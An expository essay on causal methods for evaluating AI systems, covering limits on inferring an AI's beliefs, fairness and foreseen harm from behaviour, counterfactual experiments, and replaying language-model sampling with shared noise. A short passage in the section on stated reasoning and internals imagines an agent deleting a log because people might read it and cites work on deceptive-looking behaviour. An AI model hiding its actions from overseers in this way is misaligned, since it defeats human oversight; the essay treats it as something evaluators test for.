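Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two drugs, A and B. In training, 40% of patients recover with drug A and 60% with drug B. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a third drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to a level that 40% of patients have naturally. They construct two inner models that match all the training data but lead to opposite choices.

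| | Recovery with drug A | Recovery with drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Training environment, both inner models | 40% | 60% |
| With the third drug, inner model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| With the third drug, inner model 2 | 80% | 40% |
| With the third drug, all possible inner models | 20% to 80% | 40% to 100% |

The last row follows from what the AI has seen. Patients who naturally have this blood pressure and recover with drug A make up 20% of all patients, and those who have it and recover with drug B make up 40%. The other 60% of patients don't naturally have this blood pressure, and the AI has never seen how they respond when a drug changes theirs, so it could believe that all or none of them would recover.

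An evaluator can rule out the AI choosing drug A if drug B's lowest possible recovery rate is above drug A's highest. If 90% of patients had this blood pressure naturally, recovery would be uncertain for only the other 10%, and ranges such as 50% to 60% for drug A and 85% to 95% for drug B would rule out drug A. Observing the AI in more environments also narrows the ranges. But if the AI learns only that blood pressure now works differently, and not how, the evaluator cannot rule out either drug, however much training behaviour they observe.

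These calculations also assume that the evaluator knows what the AI is trying to achieve. If its real goal could be anything, its behaviour in training gives no information about what it will choose elsewhere. If the real goal is closely related to the measured one, Bellot and colleagues can still derive bounds, but they are wider.

### Does the system mean to be fair?

Bellot and colleagues adapt counterfactual fairness to an AI's own beliefs. Suppose an AI decides whether to grant loans, and its utility is 1 if the result is good and 0 if it is bad. For a decision d about applicants from group 0 with recorded characteristics c, the perceived fairness gap is

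Υ = Ê[Y(d, group 1) | group 0, c] − Ê[Y(d) | group 0, c].

This gap is how much better the AI believes the decision would turn out if the same applicants belonged to group 1. Bellot and colleagues say the AI "intends" to be fair if the gap is zero for every decision and every set of characteristics.

Their Theorem 5 gives the tightest possible bounds:

−E[Y(d) | group 0, c] ≤ Υ ≤ 1 − E[Y(d) | group 0, c].

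Grounding fixes the second term of the gap, but the AI could believe anything about how these applicants would fare in the other group. If decision d turns out well for 70% of them, the gap could therefore be anywhere from −70 to +30 percentage points. Behaviour can never show that the AI means to be unfair, because the interval always contains zero, or that it is close to fair, because the interval is always 100 points wide.

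The missing knowledge is mostly knowledge of interventions, the second rung, although the theorem sounds like a limit on counterfactual knowledge. In their proof, Bellot and colleagues use the subtraction that Shpitser and Pearl used for the effect on the treated. Suppose half of applicants belong to each group, and the decision turns out well for 60% of group 1. If an experiment that presented everyone as a member of group 1 found good results for 65%, the figure for group 0 in that experiment would be (65% − 50% × 60%) / 50% = 70%. For an AI whose beliefs also matched this experiment, the gap would be zero. Opposite effects on individual applicants could still cancel out within that average.

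The result for direct discrimination also supports this reading. This second-rung quantity compares the two groups with all other characteristics held fixed. Bellot and colleagues present it as a contrast because behaviour does constrain it, but their bounds on it are never narrower than 100 points and also always contain zero. Moving to a lower rung does not help an evaluator who has no experiment on group membership.

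The gap also probably does not measure what people mean by intending to be fair. A medical AI that correctly believes a drug works better in women than in men would have a nonzero gap without meaning to treat anyone unfairly. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system treats groups differently may learn more by changing the names on CVs, as in the section on fairness, even though that experiment does not reveal the system's beliefs.

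### Does the system foresee harm?

For harm, Bellot and colleagues use the comparative definition with a yes-or-no outcome. The perceived harm of action d, compared with default d₀, is the probability in the AI's model that a person would fare well under d₀ and badly under d:

Ω = P̂(Y(d₀) = 1, Y(d) = 0).

Their Theorem 6 is meant to bound this quantity, but the bounds they print do not fit the definition. The preprint by Bellot and colleagues and the conference version of *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* both give

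max(0, E[Y(d)] + E[Y(d₀)] − 1) ≤ Ω ≤ min(E[Y(d)], E[Y(d₀)]).

These are the bounds on the share of people who would fare well under both actions. With them, an action that always succeeds would count as harming everyone who would also have fared well under the default. The bounds that follow from the definition are the ones a trial gives for the share harmed:

max(0, E[Y(d₀)] − E[Y(d)]) ≤ Ω ≤ min(E[Y(d₀)], 1 − E[Y(d)]).

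| Success with default | Success with action | Harm, bounds as printed | Harm, bounds from the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 30% to 50% | 0% to 20% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The error does not affect the general conclusion that behaviour narrows the range of harm an AI could foresee. A medical AI that has learned the survival rates in the table's first row may believe that treatment harms nobody or that it harms 20% of patients, and its belief may be wrong.

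An AI that only maximises survival would treat in either case, so its choice doesn't show which one it believes holds. A harm-averse AI's choices reveal more, but they depend on both its beliefs and its values. With the harm-penalised objective of Richens and colleagues, the score for treating is 0.3 − λh, where h is the believed share harmed and λ is the harm aversion. An AI that refuses to treat might believe that 20% are harmed and have a harm aversion of 2, or believe that 5% are harmed and have a harm aversion of 10.

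### What capable agents must know

There is some evidence that capable agents must have accurate models of the world, which would make their beliefs easier to infer. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it can adapt to a large enough range of changes in that environment. Agents that adapt better have more accurate models. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove that an agent must have learned to predict its environment if it can achieve many different goals that require several steps, and that an evaluator can extract these predictions from the agent's policy.

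A blog post by kosti explains how choices can reveal a prediction. Suppose bet A pays 50 if an event happens, and bet B pays an amount that varies if it doesn't. If a player switches from A to B when B's payment rises above 10, the player's probability p for the event satisfies 50p = 10(1 − p), so p is about 17%.

These theorems are consistent with the medical example, in which behaviour did not reveal the AI's model, because they assume the evaluator sees more of the AI's behaviour. Bellot and colleagues' evaluator has watched the AI only in training, whereas Richens and Everitt's result relies on the agent's choices under many changes to the environment. An evaluator who could watch the medical AI treat patients on the third drug would learn which of the two drugs it believes is better for them.

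None of this requires agents to have counterfactual knowledge. If an agent's goal doesn't refer to what would have happened otherwise, the expected utility of each policy depends only on that policy's results. For example, an agent could make the best choice for both of Wu and Wang's subgroups of patients without knowing in which of them the treatment harms people. Learning from mistakes doesn't require a coupling either. A doctor choosing a second drug after the first has failed needs to know how well the second works in patients for whom the first failed, and a trial in such patients can measure this.

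A capable agent may have beliefs about counterfactuals, but its competence does not show that it has them or that they are accurate. Good performance on ordinary tasks therefore does not show that a system could recognise harm to individuals, which matters if its designers want it to avoid such harm.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorems to agents that see only part of their environment and to environments that involve chance. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and models that predict actions, and that some would say even a policy implicitly contains one. In the theorems, the term means predictions that an evaluator could work out from the agent's choices, so an agent can have a world model without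 a separate component that stores it.

### Stated reasoning and internal states

An evaluator can't determine a system's beliefs about harm from its behaviour alone, but its written reasoning might reveal them. A medical AI could write that a treatment will kill some patients who would otherwise have lived. If the AI only maximises survival, an evaluator could never infer this belief from its choices. Ward and colleagues give a simple example of reasoning that matches behaviour. They told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana" and explained that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, and it moved on to "banana" once the user had said it.

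Such agreement does not establish that the written reason caused the action. An evaluator can test this with a second-rung experiment, by deleting or changing the reason and letting the system continue. If the system acts differently, the written reason mattered. If it acts the same way, the reason may have been irrelevant, or the system may have had another sufficient reason, as with Alice's donation.

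An evaluator with access to a model's internals can run similar experiments on states that the model never puts into words. The evaluator might find a state that seems to represent the belief that people will read the log, switch that state off, and see whether the agent still deletes the log. Shkolnikov (2026) found that deceptive-looking behaviour can arise without a deceptive mechanism, which is a reason to examine internals as well as outputs. The main difficulty is knowing what the state represents. A language model's apparent beliefs also change easily with context, so a state that represents a belief in one conversation may not do so in another. The evaluator would need to repeat the experiment across many contexts before treating the state as evidence of what the model believes.

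## Measuring counterfactuals by special experiments and by re-running the system

An ordinary randomised trial measures average results, but other experiments can measure some third-rung quantities directly. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) work out which ones in *Counterfactual Realizability*. They call a quantity realizable if some sequence of physical steps produces samples from its distribution. This differs from identifiability, which means that the quantity can be calculated from other data and stated assumptions. Some quantities that can't be calculated from a trial are realizable by another kind of experiment.

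The main constraint is that a unit can go through each causal mechanism only once. A patient who has taken a drug can't go back and not take it. An antidote doesn't solve the problem, because the patient may have changed in the meantime, for example by developing a tolerance.

### Counterfactual randomization

A standard trial overrides the choice a person would have made, whereas counterfactual randomization preserves it, for example by recording the choice before assigning the treatment. Researchers could ask each participant whether they would use a chatbot, and then decide at random who gets it. Among those who said yes, comparing the people who got the chatbot with those who didn't gives its effect on the people who would choose it. Unlike Shpitser and Pearl's subtraction, this method works with any number of options, provided people report their choices accurately.

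Another way to measure a counterfactual is to change an attribute only as one mechanism perceives it. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine an AI system that issues speeding tickets from traffic-camera footage. Auditors suspect that it penalises cars of certain colours. But colour could also affect how fast a car goes, by changing how its driver behaves or how others react to it. The auditors therefore want the natural direct effect of colour on tickets. In Raghavan and Bareinboim's causal diagram, the auditors couldn't calculate this effect even from an experiment that gave drivers cars of random colours.

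They can measure it by editing the videos. If they turn a blue car red in the footage, the system sees a red car, while the speed is still what it was in the blue one. Suppose they assign cars to drivers at random and find these ticket rates:

| Footage | Ticket rate |
|---|---|
| Blue cars | 10% |
| The same blue cars, edited to look red | 14% |
| Red cars | 17% |

The direct effect of changing the colour from blue to red is 4 percentage points. The other 3 points come from differences in speed. The calculation assumes that colour reaches the system only through the pixels the auditors changed. Changing the names on CVs, as in the section on fairness, works the same way.

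Such an edit is often impossible. For example, to measure how much of a chatbot's effect on well-being doesn't come from lost sleep, researchers would need to let the chatbot affect people's well-being without affecting their sleep.

### What these experiments can and cannot reach

Raghavan and Bareinboim provide an algorithm that uses a causal diagram and a list of possible interventions to determine whether a quantity is realizable. If experimenters could separately control what every mechanism perceives, a quantity would be realizable unless measuring it required observing the same variable under two different conditions in one unit. The direct effect of colour is realizable under this rule, because measuring it requires only one journey by each car and one decision by the system about that car.

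No experiment can sample from the joint distribution of Y(0) and Y(1), whatever the causal diagram, because the mechanism that produces Y would have to run twice on the same unit. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference and often assume it, but Raghavan and Bareinboim derive it from their more general constraint. Experiments therefore cannot directly measure the share of people a treatment harms or the probability that a user's crisis would not have happened without a chatbot.

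#### Two applications

The joint distribution of two different outcomes can be realizable. In one of Raghavan and Bareinboim's examples, a college uses one AI model to screen applicants for admission and another for financial aid. The college wants to ensure that applicants from group 1 who pass the admissions screen but are refused aid would also have been refused aid if they had been in group 0.

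A standard test gives both models the same applicant name, first one typical of one group and then one typical of the other. This test can miss discrimination. Suppose half of applicants study science and half study art. With a group 1 name, the admissions model passes only the science students and the aid model refuses only the science students. With a group 0 name, the admissions model passes only the art students and the aid model refuses only the art students. Half of applicants pass and are refused aid in either case, so the test finds no difference. Yet every group 1 applicant who passed and was refused aid would have received it as a member of group 0.

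The college can detect this by giving the two models different names for the same applicant. In Raghavan and Bareinboim's simulations, about half of 1,000 classifiers trained with second-rung fairness penalties violated the college's condition by more than 5 percentage points, while those trained on the direct measurement nearly always met it. The method assumes that only the name reveals an applicant's race, which is more plausible when CVs are highly standardised.

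The other example is a social media user who wants to stay within a daily time limit. Each evening she uses either a computer or a phone, and the platform may be exploiting her habits.

| Strategy | Evenings within the limit |
|---|---|
| Follow her inclination | 65% |
| Use the device with the best average result | 70% |
| Note her inclination, then use the device that works best given it | 75% |
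| Also log in on a random device first, and take account of the adverts she sees | 80% |

For decision problems of this form, Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that the last strategy is the best that any realizable data can support. The strategy doesn't require knowing how she would have fared with each device on the same evening.

#### Assumptions that experiments can test

In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim use realizability to separate testable causal assumptions from untestable ones. Suppose diet affects both weight and cholesterol, and nothing else links the two. The standard third-rung model assumes that a person's possible weights on all diets are independent of their possible cholesterol levels on all diets. No experiment could fully test this assumption, because nobody can observe a person's weight on two diets at once.

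Yang and Bareinboim define two kinds of causal model that lie between the second and third rungs. These models include only assumptions that counterfactual randomization could in principle refute. They support fewer conclusions than a full third-rung model and can't give the share of people who would recover only if treated.

*Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) makes a similar distinction when choosing which experiments to run. Researchers can assign an infinite cost to experiments that nobody can conduct. The paper's examples include several ordinary, feasible trials, but it treats "no harm" (monotonicity) as an assumption because no trial can measure it.

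### Re-running software

An evaluator can restore software to an earlier state and run it again, which is impossible with a patient. The auditors could show the speeding-ticket system every clip in both colours. Suppose it issues tickets for 100 of 1,000 clips when the cars are blue and 140 when they are red. From these totals alone, the number of drivers who would avoid a ticket if their car looked red could be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the system is deterministic, comparing the two results for each clip gives the exact number. For example, the auditors might find that making the cars red removes 15 tickets and adds 55.

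An evaluator can do the same with an agent in a simulated world by controlling the random numbers. The evaluator can then compare two actions under the same wind, as in the vase example. Starting both runs with the same random seed isn't always enough. If the agent takes an extra step in one run that uses up a random number, later events in the two runs will use different numbers. The simulator can avoid this by tying each random number to a particular event, such as the wind on the third day.

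The evaluator also needs access to the simulator that produced the original run, not just a model that imitates it. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) discusses simulated robot tasks in which hidden disturbances, such as variations in friction, affect the result. Two models may produce the same visible movements but infer different disturbances for a particular run. They can then make different predictions about what would have happened in that run if the robot had acted differently.

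An evaluator can re-run a chatbot but can't reset the person who used it. If a user had a crisis after talking to a chatbot, the evaluator could replay the conversation with a safer design and see how that design would have replied to the user's first worrying message. But the user might have responded differently to the new reply, and re-running the chatbot can't show how. Another language model could play the user, but that would only show how the simulated user responds. The same problem arises when an agent's actions affect markets or other people outside the simulation.

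### How the answer depends on the sampler

Even the chatbot's side of the conversation involves a choice of coupling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and a procedure called the sampler picks one at random.

Suppose a model can answer only yes or no. It says yes 60% of the time in response to the prompt a user sent, and 30% of the time in response to another prompt. On this occasion it said yes. The probability that it would have said yes to the other prompt depends on how the sampler uses its random noise:

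| Sampler | Yes to both | Yes only to actual prompt | Yes only to other prompt | No to both | Chance of yes to other prompt, given yes to actual one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 30% | 30% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| Independent draws | 18% | 42% | 12% | 28% | 30% |
| Opposite coupling | 0% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |

Each sampler outputs "yes" 60% of the time on the actual prompt and 30% of the time on the other prompt. An evaluator who could only send prompts and read the answers could never tell which sampler the model used.

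The range is even wider in the other direction. If the model answered yes to the prompt with the 30% rate, the probability that it would have answered yes to the other prompt could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

#### Gumbel-max sampling

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, generate counterfactual text with a Gumbel-max sampler. Triantafyllou and colleagues used the same family of causal models to assign responsibility. The sampler gives every possible token t a random number uₜ, drawn from a skewed bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest value of

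log pₜ + uₜ,

where pₜ is the token's probability. This chooses each token as often as its probability requires. Because the noise is separate from the probabilities, an evaluator can keep the noise and change the prompt.

Gumbel-max sampling has a property called counterfactual stability. If the sampler chose token A, it would have chosen token B under another prompt only if that prompt multiplied B's probability by a larger factor than A's. For example, suppose the model chose A when A had a probability of 60% and B had 40%. If another prompt had raised A to 70% and lowered B to 30%, the model would still have chosen A.

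To replay a text, Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each token. Reusing the original seed isn't enough, because a changed prompt may have a different number of tokens, which would match the noise to the wrong tokens.

Researchers had the language model Llama 3 8B write a story about a sea captain called Lyra who finds a magical island but ends up alone. They replaced her name with Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. The story diverged after a few words with new noise, while with the original noise it continued as before for a while, until the captain was reunited with her lost love. That last difference must come from the name, because the noise was the same. Across 4,000 edited texts from two models, replays with the original noise stayed closer to the original text than those with new noise.

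Evaluators can also use the method to look for bias. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B generate census records for 114 fictional people, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record. Men and women had the same median income in the original records. Yet most of the men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most of the women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. An evaluator could measure the average effect by regenerating the records with new noise, but the results for individual records depend on the sampler.

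#### Inferring the noise afterwards

Evaluators often have a text but no record of the noise that produced it. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, assume Gumbel-max sampling and draw noise values that could have produced the text. They then reuse those values to generate what an altered version of the model would have written.

They use this to test whether changes to a model have unintended effects. One change was meant to make GPT2-XL, an older language model, place the Louvre in Rome. It also altered unrelated texts that began with the opening words of Wikipedia sentences, by about 10–15% in edit distance. Other interventions altered such texts more. Only 54.6% of the counterfactual versions of sentences about the Louvre put the museum in Rome, while the rest still put it in Paris. The changed sentences often differed in other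 ways too.

### Comparing models with the same noise

Shared noise can also reduce the cost of comparing models. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, give two models the same noise so that neither has better luck. This doesn't change the expected difference between their scores, which is a second-rung quantity, but it can reduce the variance of the estimate:

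variance with separate noise = variance with shared noise + 2 × covariance of the scores under shared noise.

Suppose one model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and another does so 50% of the time. With separate noise, the variance of the difference in their scores is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49. With shared Gumbel-max noise, the better model is right whenever the other is, so only the better model is right in 10% of runs and the two score the same in the rest. The variance is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and an evaluator needs 82% fewer runs for the same precision.

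Corvelo Benz and colleagues found smaller but still large reductions in the number of samples needed. When they compared two small Llama models on college computer science questions, shared noise reduced the number by 40%. The reduction was as high as 75% for more similar models, but there was almost none for very different ones.

Shared noise can also change rankings based on how often one model's answer beats another's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts, each of which has one good and one bad answer:

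| Model | Good answers to prompt 1 | Good answers to prompt 2 | Average | Win rate, separate noise | Win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% | 70% | 15.45% | 5.25% |
| B | 48% | 90% | 69% | 15.68% | 2.25% |
| C | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.23% | 3.00% |

Model C ranks first when the models use separate noise, but model A ranks first when they share it. Corvelo Benz and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent advantage in existing rankings may be due to randomness. But these two rankings differ only because a win rate counts a tie the same as a loss. If the evaluator subtracts losses from wins, A ranks first with either kind of noise, because the result depends only on how often each model gives a good answer. That seems simpler than choosing how to couple the noise, although shared noise would still reduce the number of samples needed.

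### Counterfactuals about meaning

Keeping the same noise for each token can give strange results when a token's meaning changes with the context. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text adventure that meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. If the agent had met a lion instead, option 2 would have been to face the animal. A token-level method makes facing the lion more likely because the agent chose "2" when it met the bear, even though that choice was cautious.

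Pona and colleagues instead label each action by its meaning, such as "cautious" or "courageous". Their method uses the observed action's label to infer a label for the agent's choice in the new situation, then selects actions that fit the inferred label. The evaluator can choose the labels or have another language model suggest them.

In a test on 250 short biographies, researchers changed GPT2-XL's internal states to make it write about women instead of men. The counterfactual biography gave the person a different profession in 4% of cases with their method and 40% with the token-level method. In another test, they changed a word in the prompt, and the main emotion of the text that followed changed in 2% of cases with their method and 32% with the token-level method.

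These results show that the method preserves the chosen labels, as intended, but not that the original model would have kept the same profession. Choosing to preserve the profession is also a choice of coupling. An evaluator who wanted to know whether changing a person's sex changes their profession would need a method that doesn't fix the profession in advance.

### Is asking again enough?

Beckers (2025) argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that a language model's counterfactuals can be defined without any of this machinery. To find out what a model might have said to another prompt, an evaluator can send it that prompt as many times as necessary. In the yes-or-no example, the answer is 30% whatever the model said the first time, because Beckers holds that chance outcomes under different conditions are independent.

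Computers produce "random" numbers by deterministic calculation, so one could try to reconstruct the exact noise. Beckers objects that the answer would then depend on irrelevant details. For example, if a model's random seed comes from the clock, what it would have said to another prompt on Tuesday may differ from what it would have said on Wednesday. He thinks it is better to treat the sampler as its designers intend, as a source of pure chance.

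He also objects that Gumbel-max sampling imposes more than stability. Suppose a model outputs red 30% of the time, blue 40% and green 30%, and this time it outputs blue. With another prompt, it would output red 40% of the time, green 60% and blue never. Under Gumbel-max sampling, the probability that it would have output green with the other prompt is 65%, not 60%. Nothing about the output "blue" seems to justify the extra five points, and stability doesn't require them.

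Stability can also be unhelpful when someone tries to explain an output by looking for a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different output. A method that favours similar outputs makes such changes harder to find. Beckers accepts that stability is useful for some purposes and shows how to add it to his own account without modifying the sampler.

But independent draws also have a problem. In one of Beckers's examples, a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, each with equal probability, whichever of two prompts it receives. By his account, there is a 99.9% chance that the other prompt would have led to a different number, even though the prompt doesn't affect the probabilities. The same problem arises when comparing the vase on one day with the vase on a separate simulated day. An evaluator who counted changed outputs would mistake chance differences for effects of the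 prompt.

For judging responsibility, Beckers's position still seems better than relying on the sampler. Suppose two companies use the same model with different samplers, and any given reply is equally likely from either chatbot. It would be odd if one company were more responsible for a harmful reply because of how its software converts random numbers into words. An evaluator can often avoid the choice by reporting both rates, 60% and 30%, and making no claim about the single reply. If the evaluator has to make a claim about one reply, they can report how the answer varies between couplings. De Lara gives a general way to do this, which changes the coupling while keeping the results of all interventions the same.

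#### Evaluators with only an interface

Many outside evaluators can only send prompts to a model and read its replies.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Possible through an ordinary interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again (Beckers) | Repeated replies to each prompt | Yes |
| Counterfactuals about meaning (Pona and colleagues) | Many replies and a way to label them | Yes |
| Comparing models with shared noise (Corvelo Benz and colleagues) | Token probabilities from both models and, in the basic version, the same set of tokens | Only if the provider shares the probabilities |
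| Replaying a text (Chatzi and colleagues) | Control of the sampler and its stored states | No |
| Inferring the noise (Ravfogel and colleagues) | Token probabilities from the original and altered models | Only if the provider shares the probabilities |

The default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, is a version of Gumbel-max, so a company that uses it and stores the sampler's states could replay its own model's replies as they were generated. Common settings that limit sampling to the most likely tokens don't prevent a replay, but they can break the stability property.

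Evaluators can also test a model's explanations of its own answers by asking again. For example, if the explanation is that the answer would have been different had a patient been younger, they can change the age in the prompt and see how often the answer changes. This is a second-rung experiment, so its result doesn't depend on the choice of coupling.

### Claims about a model's internals

Interpretability researchers, who study how AI models work internally, also make claims on different rungs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these claims often go further than the evidence. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could read roughly half as being on a higher rung than the methods could support. They attribute this to the field's unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

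Their examples include activation patching, in which researchers replace some of a model's internal values, often with values from another run. Suppose patching one group of components raises the share of harmful requests a model refuses from 40% to 60%. This is second-rung evidence that intervening on those components can change the refusal rate. Other components might produce the same change, and the model might still refuse without these ones, so the result doesn't justify calling them "the" refusal mechanism, as papers may do. Patching could also have opposite effects on different requests, which the average wouldn't show.

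Joshi and colleagues consider third-rung guarantees exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice, but the difficulty may be smaller for a single prompt. A model usually computes its token probabilities deterministically, so researchers can switch off the components, run the same prompt again and see exactly how the probability of refusal changes. They must specify what else they hold fixed, such as whether later components may respond to the change. Even a complete set of these results wouldn't show that the components are the only ones that can produce refusals, or that they play the same role in untested prompts.
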